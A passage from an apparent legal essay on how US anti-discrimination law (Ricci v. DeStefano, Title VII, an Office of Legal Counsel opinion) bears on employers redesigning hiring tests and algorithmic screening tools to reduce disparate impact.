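Discarding the results is also legally risky. New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

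The same decision left employers more freedom before a test begins, when they may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance, whatever their race. An employer could therefore drop a filter on employment gaps, or a game unrelated to the job, for all applicants. The exploration bonus that Li and colleagues tested without information on race or sex would also apply one rule to everyone, and it still selected a higher share of Black and Hispanic applicants than recruiters did.

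The Office of Legal Counsel disputes some of this, because it regards a neutral change as intentional discrimination if the employer's purpose is to alter the racial balance. Yet the Office accepts in its opinion that under Title VII, an employer can also be liable for refusing an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. To know whether such an alternative exists, an employer has to compare how each version of its tool affects different groups. The employer is safest if it does this before using the tool on applicants and records why the version it chooses is at least as good at identifying people who can do the job.
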